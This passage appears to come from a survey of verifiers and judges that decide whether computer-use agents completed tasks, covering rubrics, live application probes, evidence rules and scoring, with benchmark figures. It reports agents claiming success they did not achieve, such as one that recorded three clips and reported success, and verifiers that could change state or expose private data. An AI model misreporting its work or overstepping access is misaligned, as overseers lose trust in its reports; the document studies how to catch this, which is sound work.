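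A third model, the Reviewer, then looks for weaknesses in the evidence. It may find that no milestone covers the final state, that a description is too lenient, or that the only evidence for a change is the agent's own account of it. The Selector and Verifier respond to these objections, and the exchange continues until the Reviewer raises no more objections or the exchange reaches its round limit. Finally, the Judge gives a verdict based on the whole exchange.

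Li and colleagues removed each part in turn, with Qwen3-VL-235B as the backbone, and tested the results on OGRBench without a ten-screenshot limit:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No Selector: check every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Verifier: assume that every milestone succeeded | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
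| No Judge: pass only if every milestone succeeded | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

When the system checks every step, it passes about 158 failed runs instead of about 45. Li and colleagues call this evidence dilution, because many correct but unimportant steps hide the one that decided the outcome. Wan and colleagues found that extra screenshots also make a judge more likely to pass failed runs, although the system here examines the steps one at a time.

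The last row shows why milestones can't replace criteria. When every milestone had to succeed, the system passed only about 35 of the 700 successful runs. Agents often click the wrong button, notice and recover, which fails a milestone but doesn't affect the result. A criterion about the final state, such as the user's line length being 50, can still be met after such a mistake.

Milestones carry another risk because the Selector sees the run when choosing them. Rosset and colleagues found that criteria written this way tend to fit what the agent did. The Reviewer counters this tendency, but mostly by making the system stricter. Adding it raises precision by 7.1 points and lowers recall by 6.1, so accuracy improves by only 1.1 points. A milder version, which offers suggestions instead of looking for faults, reaches almost the same accuracy with more balanced errors. Li and colleagues chose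 the stricter version because they consider false positives especially harmful in training.

### Searching a written timeline

SeekJudge, the system by Wan and colleagues, turns the run into text before it looks for evidence. For each step, one model compares the screenshots from before and after the action and describes the change in a few lines. Another identifies which button or field the agent acted on, since the recording may contain only a click at coordinates such as (128, 453).

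A third model, the Seek agent, reads the resulting timeline. If the timeline isn't enough for a verdict, the Seek agent chooses a screenshot and writes a question about it. A fourth model receives only that screenshot and question, and returns a short answer. The search can continue for up to eight rounds. In the VS Code task, the timeline might show that the GUI agent entered 50 in a line-length field, and the Seek agent could then check whether the User or the Workspace tab was selected.

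Each call therefore includes at most two images, however long the run is. For a run with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single request is about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 for OS-Themis and 80,000 for CUAJudge. Wan and colleagues extrapolate from their measurements that SeekJudge could handle about 700 images before reaching a limit of 128,000 tokens, compared with about 160 for OS-Themis and 90 for CUAJudge.

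Most of the measured benefit comes from the timeline. Wan and colleagues tested parts of the system with large models on 278 deliberately difficult runs. With the complete timeline but no search, F1 was 72.6%. Removing the descriptions of what changed lowered it to 67.1%, while adding the search to the complete timeline raised it to 74.9%. The search helped more in identifying which steps were wrong, raising F1 from 38.7% to 45.7%.

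How well the design works also depends heavily on the models that run it. On OGRBench, SeekJudge with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had a recall of 90.8% but a precision of 67.3%, which implies that it passed about 44% of failed runs. A 9-billion-parameter model that Wan and colleagues trained for all four roles reached about 85% on both measures and passed about 14% of failed runs. The trained version started from a newer model, so training may not account for the whole difference.

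SeekJudge uses general scoring instructions instead of a rubric for each task. The Seek agent chooses its questions as it goes, so it may never ask about a detail that the timeline omits. If the description of the VS Code step said only that the agent changed a setting, the Seek agent might not check which tab was open. A written criterion about scope would call for that check, so combining task-specific rubrics with SeekJudge's questioning could work well. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, also searches over several turns, viewing images one at a time and returning to suspicious passages.

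### Judging the run as a video

Song and colleagues' model, ExeVRM, uses no written criteria. It receives the instruction and a video with one frame for each step, and predicts whether the agent succeeded. It does not receive a list of actions or a record of the agent's reasoning. It learned what counts as success from about 53,000 labelled examples.

Most public recordings show successful runs, so Song and colleagues had to create failures. They showed GPT-5.2 part of a successful run and had it write an instruction that would be plausible in the same application but didn't match what happened. For example, a recording that shows the line length being set might be paired with an instruction about tab size. GPT-5.2 also marked the step where the mismatch became clear, which helped train ExeVRM to locate errors.

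To fit the video into memory at 720p, the system removes parts of the frames that carry little information. It divides each frame into small patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. One rule removes large uniform areas, such as an empty background. The other compares each patch with the last version kept at the same position. If $\mathbf{v}_i^{(t)}$ is the patch at position $i$ in frame $t$, and $\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the last version kept, the rule retains the new patch only if

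$$\cos\left(\mathbf{v}_i^{\text{ref}}, \mathbf{v}_i^{(t)}\right) \le 0.9999.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the rule removes only patches that have barely changed. It therefore keeps one copy of a menu that stays on the screen for 20 steps, but keeps a new copy of a number that changes from 40 to 50.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, removing unchanged patches gave 80.3% accuracy, and removing uniform areas gave 77.6%. Using both gave 80.1% and needed less memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full method at 720p was 84.7% accurate, versus 81.5% for whole frames at 360p. Most of the improvement was in recall, which rose from 80.5% to 87.7%.

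ExeVRM scored 84.7% on the 789 test runs and GPT-5.2 scored 75.0%, but the test favours ExeVRM. Three of the four groups of runs come largely from successful recordings, so most of their failures are probably recordings paired with the wrong instruction, a kind of failure ExeVRM saw in training. ExeVRM has a clear lead only on these three groups. On the fourth, which consists of real attempts by agents on Ubuntu, ExeVRM and GPT-5.2 both scored 82.5%, and ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro scored 85.1%. That group covers only ten tasks, so the small differences mean little.

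People can't edit ExeVRM's criteria as they could a rubric, although the model can indicate when the first error occurred. ExeVRM also doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so unless that answer appears on the screen, it can't detect whether the agent reported the correct 2.8% or an incorrect 6.2%.

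## Checking criteria in the application after the run

A recording shows only what was on the screen while the agent worked. If an agent edits a document and stops, the last screenshot may look much the same whether or not the edit was saved. A new entry in an app's database may differ from what the form showed, and a setting may be on a page that the agent never opened. Some verifiers therefore use the application themselves after the agent has finished, to check the result.

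### Sending a second agent to look

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ProRe*, divide this work between two models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, reads the instruction, works out what a successful result would look like and writes a short search task. A second agent, the evaluator, then operates the app to find the evidence. These are some of the published examples, slightly shortened:

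| User's instruction | Search task for the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Create a contact for Hugo Pereira with this number | What is the phone number for Hugo Pereira? |
| Move a photo from the Podcasts folder to DCIM | Check that it is in DCIM and not in Podcasts |
| Move a note from StudyGuides to MeetingMinutes | Find the note in MeetingMinutes |
| Delete duplicate expenses but keep one of each | Check that the list contains no duplicates |

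The search tasks act as criteria and can have the same gaps. The search for the note would succeed even if the agent had copied the note instead of moving it, although the search for the photo guards against that mistake. An agent that deleted every expense would pass a check for duplicates because none would remain.

The recording can still reveal such mistakes. The evaluator summarises the original run and its own search as short claims. The reasoner decides whether these claims confirm, contradict or complement each other, then gives the verdict.

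Dai and colleagues argue that looking for a result is easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, the evaluator completed 66.7% of the search tasks and 53.6% of the original tasks, averaging 6.2 steps on the search tasks and 14.7 on the original ones.

ProRe's verdicts matched those of AndroidWorld's official programs on 93.7% of runs, averaged over three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only the recording. For one agent, V-Droid, the difference was about four of 116 runs. With other reasoners or weaker evaluators, ProRe's agreement on V-Droid's runs fell as low as 85%, below the best recording-only judge's 89.6%. ProRe costs about 6 cents per task, roughly four times as much as that judge.

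Searching the app helped little without a well-chosen target. When the evaluator received only a stock question about the key states of the task, false positives fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs, but false negatives rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. The evaluator may mistake a failed search for a missing result. Accuracy rose from 89.5% with the stock question to 91.4% when the reasoner wrote a specific search task, and to 93.1% when it also compared claims.

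### Looking at the recording first

ProRe searches the app after every run, even if the recording already settles the matter. VAGEN, the verifier from *Agentic Reward Modeling*, works through up to three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the last screenshot.
2. If these are inconclusive, it opens earlier screenshots that the summary suggests are relevant.
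3. If the recording still doesn't settle the task, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the application itself.

A separate model writes the summary and leaves out the agent's plans, which may describe things that never happened.

On OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human-checked labels 92.9% of the time, ProRe 87.3%, and the best recording-only judge 84.7%. VAGEN's lead over ProRe fell from 5.6 points to 2.9 when the labels came from the benchmark's own scripts, so the choice of labels accounts for about half of the lead. On AndroidWorld, the two verifiers' scores differed by two runs out of 116.

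The researchers also removed parts of VAGEN and measured its agreement with the OSWorld scripts:

| Version | Runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| No control of the interface | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Recording only | 78.5% | 79.2% |

Operating the interface mattered more than running code, perhaps because a verifier that can click can usually find the page a user would check. When VAGEN checked Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode, it opened the notification panel and found the toggle off before it ran any shell command.

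VAGEN's prompt contains only general questions, such as whether the agent fully achieved the objective. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a verifier for Ubuntu that first proposes the conditions for completing the task, then checks them with system commands, application-specific tools, and the graphical interface. These conditions show what the verifier checks, but the model still has to write them correctly for software that may be unfamiliar.

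### Inspecting the application before writing the rubric

In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues deal with this problem by having the verifier inspect a live machine before it writes the rubric. The verifier lists the installed apps, the relevant folders and the structure of the databases. The rubric it then writes divides the task into hard requirements, which must all hold, and soft ones, which cannot cause the run to fail.

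Only the instruction can justify a hard requirement. The verifier uses what it learns from the application to interpret the user's words and decide where to look for evidence. If the user wants to save a note, the note must have the right text and still be there later. The verifier can check the folder it found, but a note saved elsewhere can still pass.

The rubric prompt contains further rules against phantom criteria. The model must not require a storage location, a technical constant or a sequence of clicks that the instruction doesn't mention. It must also read counts strictly, so "take one video" means that exactly one new video exists after the run.

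The verdict in one published case depends on this rule. A user asked an Android agent for one video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A model-written program and a judge that saw the last screenshot both passed the run. Sun and colleagues' verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media store and failed it. The verifier counts new files by comparing the app's storage with a record from before the run. The strict reading matches the benchmark, though some users wouldn't mind two extra clips.

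A model that inspects the application before writing criteria may fit them to what the agent has already done, as happened with the early Universal Verifier. The rule about hard requirements should limit this risk, but Sun and colleagues don't measure how well it works. Inspecting a copy of the machine from before the run would provide much of the same information without the risk.

### Observed state and the agent's claims

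Where possible, the verifier writes two checks that use different sources for each hard requirement. A check consists of permitted read operations, such as opening a file or querying a database, and a condition that their output must satisfy. A restricted program evaluates exact conditions, and a model judges those that depend on meaning or appearance.

The system labels each piece of evidence by its source. Files, database entries and screenshots taken after an action count as "attested", because they show the state of the task. The agent's completion message and screenshots taken before the action being checked are only "asserted". The verifying model can use asserted evidence to decide where to look next, but not to show that a requirement is met. The software that runs the checks assigns the labels, so the model can't relabel the agent's claim as an observation.

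Evidence also differs in how long it lasts. A saved file will still be there after the app closes, while text on the screen may disappear. On a live machine, the rules for each requirement are:

| Status | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Met | One attested observation of stored state that supports the requirement |
| Unmet | Contrary evidence from at least two separate checks |
| Unknown | Anything less |

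Requiring two checks for "unmet" makes sense because a check made in the wrong place can find nothing even when the criterion is met. Preferring stored state works less well for results that exist only on the screen, such as a timer that the agent set but didn't start.

The run succeeds if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. If none is unmet but some remain unknown, the verifier abstains. It also abstains if repeated checks of the run give conflicting verdicts.

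### Fewer false passes, with some runs left undecided

Sun and colleagues compared their verifier with programs written by a model, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. Besides AndroidWorld and OSWorld, they used ScienceBoard, a benchmark with scientific desktop software. Recall counts every abstention as a failure:

| Benchmark | Verifier | FPR | Recall | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
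| AndroidWorld | Generated program | 16.9% | 84.8% | 100% | 82.4% |
| | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 87.9% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | Generated program | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% | 75.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated program | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 76.9% |
| | VeriCUA | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% | 91.6% |

On OSWorld, these rates mean that VeriCUA passed 28 failed runs instead of 52, but recognised 114 of the 160 successful runs instead of 125. On ScienceBoard, it passed 7 failed runs instead of 28, but recognised 24 of the 40 successful runs instead of 29. Some of the apparent false passes on OSWorld may be errors in the benchmark's labels.

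The AndroidWorld figures should be read with more caution. The precision, recall and accuracy imply that the set had only 74 runs, and that VeriCUA wrongly passed 3 of them and the generated programs 8. Those counts would give false positive rates of 7.3% and 19.5%, which differ slightly from the published rates.

The lower recall is less harmful than it looks because VeriCUA abstained on most of the successes it missed. Based on the published rates, it abstained on about 42 of 46 on OSWorld and wrongly judged only about four to be failures. On ScienceBoard, it abstained on about 13 of 16. Someone collecting training data can set undecided runs aside or send them to a person, whereas nothing marks a wrong "failure" verdict as doubtful. But successes made up about half of the abstentions on OSWorld and only a quarter on ScienceBoard, so it would be wrong to treat all undecided runs alike.

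The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from inspecting the application before writing the rubric, because VeriCUA also had the record of storage from before the run, several checks per requirement and the option to abstain. The generated program had one attempt and was given general information about the device. It used about 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds per run on AndroidWorld, compared with 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds for VeriCUA.

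In a separate test, Sun and colleagues' verifier decided 45% of the AndroidWorld runs and had a recall of 57.6% when it could use only the visible interface. With code that read files and settings, it decided 82% and recall rose to 87.9%, while the number of false positives stayed at three. Code added little in VAGEN, probably because VAGEN can click through the application to find a setting, while Sun and colleagues' verifier, without code, can only read the screen the agent left.

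### Learning what to check and when to stop

The other *VeriCUA*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, relies on its trained judge instead of fixed evidence rules. The judge writes three to five checks and tries to settle them from the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. If it can't reach a verdict, it sends the unresolved checks to a probe, a GUI agent that returns its findings with screenshots. The probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps each.

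A good check can make most of these steps unnecessary. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes. GPT-5.4 instructed the probe to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge instructed the same probe to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to show that the run had failed.

In another task, the agent had to disable the Presenter Console, a feature of a presentation program. The trained judge's check named the condition and the menu path to the setting, "Tools → Options", and the probe confirmed the condition in two steps. When the check left out the path, the probe took nine steps and never found the setting. A useful check may need to include a location the user didn't mention, as long as the location doesn't become a requirement.

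The judge first learned from about 1,270 verification attempts by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, all of which had reached the right verdict. It then continued with reinforcement learning on new runs. In the second stage it received these rewards:

| Verdict | Without the probe | After using the probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

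Suppose that a verdict from the screenshots alone is right with probability $p$, and a verdict after probing with probability $q$. If we leave out unresolved verdicts, the expected rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without the probe:}\quad & 1.0\,p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7,\\
\text{with the probe:}\quad & 0.7\,q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3.
\end{aligned}$$

Answering immediately is better than probing when $p > (q + 0.4)/1.7$. If probing would make the judge 90% accurate, it should answer immediately only when it is more than about 76% sure. As a side effect, the schedule favors probing even when it wouldn't improve accuracy at all ($q = p$), as long as $p$ is below about 57%, because mistakes are penalized less after a probe.

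Training of this kind often compares several attempts from the same starting point. Here the starting point is the state in which an agent's run ended. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and the probe's own clicks can change it. The judge therefore gets one attempt per final state, and training compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards from other runs in the same batch:

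$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the batch's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive $A_i$ makes the judge's output more likely. The signal is noisy because a high reward may come from an easy case instead of a good check, but the noise should partly average out over many runs.

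Wang and colleagues trained the judge only on OSWorld and tested it on new runs there and on two other benchmarks. The table shows agreement with the official programs, averaged over four verdicts per run:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
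| MiniCPM-V-4.6 (1B), trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |

The trained 4-billion-parameter judge beats GPT-5.4 by 5.36 points on average, but more than two thirds of that lead comes from MobileWorld, where the same model was already ahead of GPT-5.4 before training. On OSWorld, the trained judge and GPT-5.4 are almost level. Wang and colleagues conclude that the verification strategy matters more than model size. That holds for the averages, but on OSWorld the prompted judges improved with size, from 73.73% for the 4B model to over 81% for GPT-5.4.

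Training added only 1.25 points on WebArena-Verified, or five of 400 verdicts, and the judge still disagreed with the official programs on more than a third. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge mostly accepted failed runs or rejected successful ones. Perhaps the gain was small because the judge learned where to find evidence in desktop software and had little training on websites. The 4B judge's 4-point gain on MobileWorld suggests that some of what it learned carries over beyond desktop software.

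Live inspection raised the trained judge's result on OSWorld from 74.09% without the probe to 82.00% with two rounds. Probes with 4 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters all gave between 82.0% and 82.7%, so a small model can operate the application once a good judge has written the checks. Agents trained with this verifier's rewards also solved slightly more tasks.

### Checking the verifier's own findings

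Under its prompt, the judge must accept the probe's findings unless the evidence clearly contradicts them, so if the probe misreads a settings page, the judge can repeat the mistake in its verdict. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, guard against such mistakes by separating investigation from validation.

The verifier, Sauron, receives a finished rubric. An investigator searches the final state and the record of the agent's actions, then submits each finding with the exact location of its evidence. A separate component checks the evidence at that location. It compares exact values with a program and gives anything that needs interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't sway it. A final component accepts the investigator's verdict only if validated claims support it, and any criterion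 still unresolved at the end counts as unmet.

In one example, an agent had to update a spending report. The saved report listed the Amazon total as \$1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed \$1,832.48. Either figure looks plausible alone, so the verifier can detect the error only by comparing the saved report with the record of the run.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant that calls software tools, so the results may not transfer directly to GUI agents. People had labelled 2,586 criteria for these runs. Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding the unmet criteria, against 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest of four other verifiers. In another test, the researchers planted faults in runs and compared those runs with clean versions. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf detected 74% and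 raised false alarms on 7%, even with the full record of actions.

In one kind of planted fault that is especially relevant to GUI work, the agent performs an action that should save something, but the stored data doesn't change. Sauron distinguished all of these runs from their clean versions, while Gandalf, given the full record, did slightly worse than chance.

Validation contributed less to these results than access to both sources. Removing validation lowered F1 by 0.03 and reduced the cost by 40%, while removing access to the record of actions lowered F1 by 0.15. Validation may matter more in a GUI verifier, because screenshots are easier to misread than database values.

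Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on only 65 criteria. In 62 of them, the difference came from how the criterion was interpreted, and most often Sauron applied a stricter interpretation than the annotators did. Better evidence can't resolve these differences because they stem from the rubric's wording.

### When checking changes the result

Suppose an agent edited a document but didn't save it. The verifier closes the window to look at the file, and the program asks whether to save the changes. If the verifier clicks "Save", the failed run will look like a success.

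ProRe's prompts address this by instructing the reasoner to discard any claim about something the evaluator itself caused, such as an accidental save. This works only if the evaluator's mistake is recognisable, and any later search will still find the file saved. Wang and colleagues prompt the desktop probe not to save, delete or edit anything, but each round of probing starts from whatever state the previous round left. They record the official result before the probe starts so that it can't affect their reference labels.

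VAGEN can also run in a read-only mode, in which a prompt restricts the verifier and another model checks its actions. *Agentic Reward Modeling* still warns that a verifier with shell access could delete files, change settings or expose private data, and recommends running it in a sandbox with limited permissions.

Sun and colleagues enforce the restriction in software. Their verifier can use only a fixed list of read operations, and the system rejects arguments that might inject other commands. It also compares the stored data before and after each set of checks. On Android, verification runs on a saved copy of the final state, so several attempts can start from the same point. Loading the copy takes about 15 seconds. These measures give much stronger protection than a prompt, but they also prevent the verifier from opening another page in the app.

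### Test machines and real accounts

This kind of access is easy to provide on a test machine. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues' verifier has administrator rights and can read every data store that the benchmark's own program can read. Because that program produced the labels, this access makes high agreement with them easier to reach. On an ordinary phone, apps keep much of this data private, and VAGEN doesn't use shell commands on Android for a similar reason.

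On a real website, a verifier can usually see only what the user's account shows. That may be enough to check, for example, whether an agent bought a book, since the verifier can open the list of orders. But this requires access to the account, including purchases and messages unrelated to the task. The site may also have changed since the run, so a correct report that a hotel had a free room can look false an hour later. In such a case, the recording of the run is better evidence than the live page.

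If Sun and colleagues' verifier cannot access the application, it searches the recording of the run instead, looking forward for support and backward for contradictions. A requirement counts as met only if every completed search supports it. If the task remains unresolved, the system uses the verdict a model gave before the search began, as it did on 23% of WebArena runs.

On OSReward, a set of 1,019 human-labelled runs, this method was 87.2% accurate with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model using OSReward's own prompt. The gap was much larger on the 284 hardest runs, at 70.4% against 57.0%. But the method used around 350,000 tokens per run, and a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was almost as accurate on the hardest runs (69.7%) and more accurate on the full set (89.7%).

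## Turning the criteria into one verdict

Once a verifier has evidence for each criterion, it has to combine the results into one verdict of success or failure. Some verifiers add up points and compare the total with a threshold. Some pass a run only if it meets every mandatory criterion, and others have a model read the rubric and give one overall judgment. These methods can give different verdicts on the same run even when every criterion has been judged correctly.

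### One run under three rules

Suppose a user asks when the last ferry from Oban to Craignure leaves on Saturday. The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine cover steps such as opening the ferry company's site and choosing the right ports and date. The tenth requires the agent to tell the user the departure time. The agent meets the first nine but reports only that it has found the timetable.

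The table also shows a second run, in which the agent gives the time but misses a phantom criterion, naming the ferry company:

| Rule | Departure time missing | Company name missing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the points | Pass (wrong) | Pass (right) |
| Every criterion must hold | Fail (right) | Fail (wrong) |
| One overall judgment | Probably fail | Probably pass |

The first run resembles a real one, in which an agent found the names of Brooklyn's neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. An annotator working for Rosset and colleagues initially gave the agent credit.

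Under the points rule, the weight of the missing fact decides the verdict. If the other nine criteria are worth one point each and the departure time is worth $w$, the run fails only when

$$\frac{9}{9+w} < 0.8, \quad \text{so} \quad w > 2.25.$$

With a threshold of 0.8, missing a single criterion fails a run only if that criterion is worth more than a fifth of the points. In a long rubric, even the criterion that checks the fact the user asked for may be worth less than that.

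*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in rubrics for text models, where a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria that must all hold and score them as a single item. If the date, the route and the departure time formed a group worth three points, the ferry run would earn 7 out of 10 and fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter remedy. Whatever the other criteria score, the total becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied.

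Requiring every criterion to hold has the opposite weakness, because one misjudged criterion is enough to fail a good run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge one criterion at a time. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet criteria) was 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for the longer records of coding agents. Suppose a judge recognises each met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A run that meets all ten of its criteria then passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Under the 80% rule, it would pass about 99% of the time.

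Sun and colleagues' *VeriCUA* accepts a result only if every hard requirement holds, and its recall on AndroidWorld fell as the number of hard requirements rose. A rubric writer should therefore make a criterion mandatory only if the user would reject the result without it.

AdaptRubric's judge reads the whole rubric and returns 0 or 1, without using points or counting criteria, although the rubric for tasks with several goals requires all of them to succeed. The final judge in OS-Themis also considers the evidence as a whole, and it leans towards failure when the milestones needed several rounds of revision or the results remain borderline. Gunjal and colleagues note that an overall judgment removes the need to tune weights by hand.

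The drawback is that nobody can recompute the verdict from the individual results, and the judge can reach a correct answer and then reverse it. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a set of 272 OSWorld runs with human labels, includes an analysis of 53 errors by one judge, 19 of which came from faulty reasoning. In one case, the agent had correctly set the decimal separator to a comma. The judge initially accepted this, but after further reasoning it marked the run as a failure.

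Adjusting the criteria's weights may not be worth much effort. In a test on text evaluation, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judgments on them fixed and changed only how they were weighted and grouped. Neither change consistently improved the results. This doesn't settle the ferry case, though, because that case depends on whether one criterion alone can decide the verdict.

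### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier uses a points rule for the process and an overall judgment for the outcome. The process score is $\sum e_i / \sum m_i$, the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. For the outcome, a model decides whether a reasonable user looking at the end state would consider the task done. The ferry run would count as a process success, with a score of 0.9, but an outcome failure.

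The AI research agent that revised the verifier's prompts linked the two by adding the process score to the outcome prompt, along with a rule that the judge must name a specific critical problem before failing a run that scored 95% or more. Rosset and colleagues call this the agent's most effective single change, although a later rerun showed that the resulting high kappa was partly luck. The rule should reduce false negatives over trivial faults, but a missing departure time would still be enough to fail a run.

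In practice the two measures give quite different success rates. These are the Universal Verifier's figures for two agents on three web benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Agent | Process success | Outcome success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 49.0% | 37.9% | 11.1 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 79.4% | 71.0% | 8.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 25.8% | 15.8% | 10.0 |
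| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 64.9% | 48.6% | 16.3 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 63.5% | 39.9% | 23.6 |

Rosset and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the environment, since a website can block an agent that did everything right. The threshold must also account for some of it, because an agent can still get a passing process score after a decisive mistake that loses it less than a fifth of the points. The published rates don't separate the two causes.

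The threshold also makes the process verdict less stable. Two people who scored the same run differed by 0.21 on average, which is enough to put them on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 when the threshold turned their scores into verdicts, and 0.45 when they answered yes or no directly.

### What the agent could control

To score the process fairly, the Universal Verifier separates failures the agent could have avoided from those it could not. The agent loses no process points for uncontrollable failures, such as a CAPTCHA, a login wall when it has no password, a closed business, a sold-out product or a search with no matching results. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, inventing information, skipping a required step and giving up after one failed attempt.

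The outcome question makes no such allowance, because a user who wanted a table still has no table. These are the verdicts for some common cases:

| Case | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login wall stops the agent, which reports it clearly | Success | Failure |
| The product is out of stock, and the agent says so | Success | Failure |
| One site blocks the agent, which gets the correct result elsewhere | Success | Success |
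| The agent stops before payment because it has no permission to pay | Success | Success |
| The agent stops before payment although it has permission | Failure | Failure |
| The instruction lacks an essential detail, and the agent asks for it | Success | Success |
| The agent guesses the missing detail and gets it wrong | Failure | Failure |

When a product is out of stock, the verdict depends on what the user asked. If the user asked the agent to buy the product, the user's goal is unmet. If the user asked whether it was available, "out of stock" is the answer, and the outcome is a success. An agent that buys a similar product without telling the user has made a controllable mistake, even though it had no control over the stock.

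The rules about blocked sites also don't cover an agent that tries another site and fails there too. An agent gets full process credit if it reports the obstacle without trying an alternative, and a successful outcome if an alternative works. Taking points from an agent for trying a second site and failing would be odd, since giving up too early is a controllable failure.

Stopping before payment is hard to reconcile with the outcome question. In the face wash task, the user told the agent to buy the product on Amazon, but the rubric required the agent to stop before the final transaction. The published rules count a correct stop as a success, although the user doesn't yet have the face wash. That makes sense if the user expects to confirm the payment. Someone who believes "buy it" already gives permission to pay would reasonably say the task isn't done.

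The verifier needs a similar limit on when a question to the user counts as a success. It should accept the question only if the missing detail was essential and the agent couldn't have looked it up, since otherwise the agent is leaving its own work to the user. For example, an agent asked for a flight can't continue if the user hasn't named a destination.

### The price of strictness

Rosset and colleagues assume that users care most about achieving their main goal. Someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant table on Resy would probably accept the same table through OpenTable, and most people wouldn't mind an agent rounding \$5.95 to \$6. But they would not forgive an agent for inventing a fact or adding a warranty they never asked for.

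These are assumptions about an average user, and Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that people differ on which constraints are firm. A user with credit to spend on Resy has good reason to insist on using it. Rounding to \$6 is harmless in a general price comparison but misleading if the user wanted something under \$6. Another of their examples is the question of where the 2025 NeurIPS conference takes place. Leaving out the secondary venue in Mexico City may be fine for someone who is just curious but not for someone planning to travel. When such preferences can't be inferred from the instruction, no rule for combining criteria can recover them.

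Strict checks can reject many successful runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a manual check of OSWorld's official scripts, which found no false positives but did find successful runs that the scripts had rejected. In one task, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". Another script looked for a new column only in column C, but the agent had put it in D.

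For model judges, the wording of the prompt can change the balance of errors. *CUARewardBench* compares two prompts with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. One is ZeroGUI's prompt, and the other also has the judge look for redundant steps and the first error:

| Prompt | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ZeroGUI | 34.8% | 19.4% | 72.8% |
| With redundant steps and first error | 18.0% | 30.9% | 75.4% |

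Accuracy hardly changes, but the second prompt roughly halves the false positives and rejects many more successful runs. *OSReward* (2026) therefore reports separately how many successful runs a judge accepts and how many failed runs it catches. A judge that accepts too few successful runs is too strict, and one that catches too few failed runs is too lenient.

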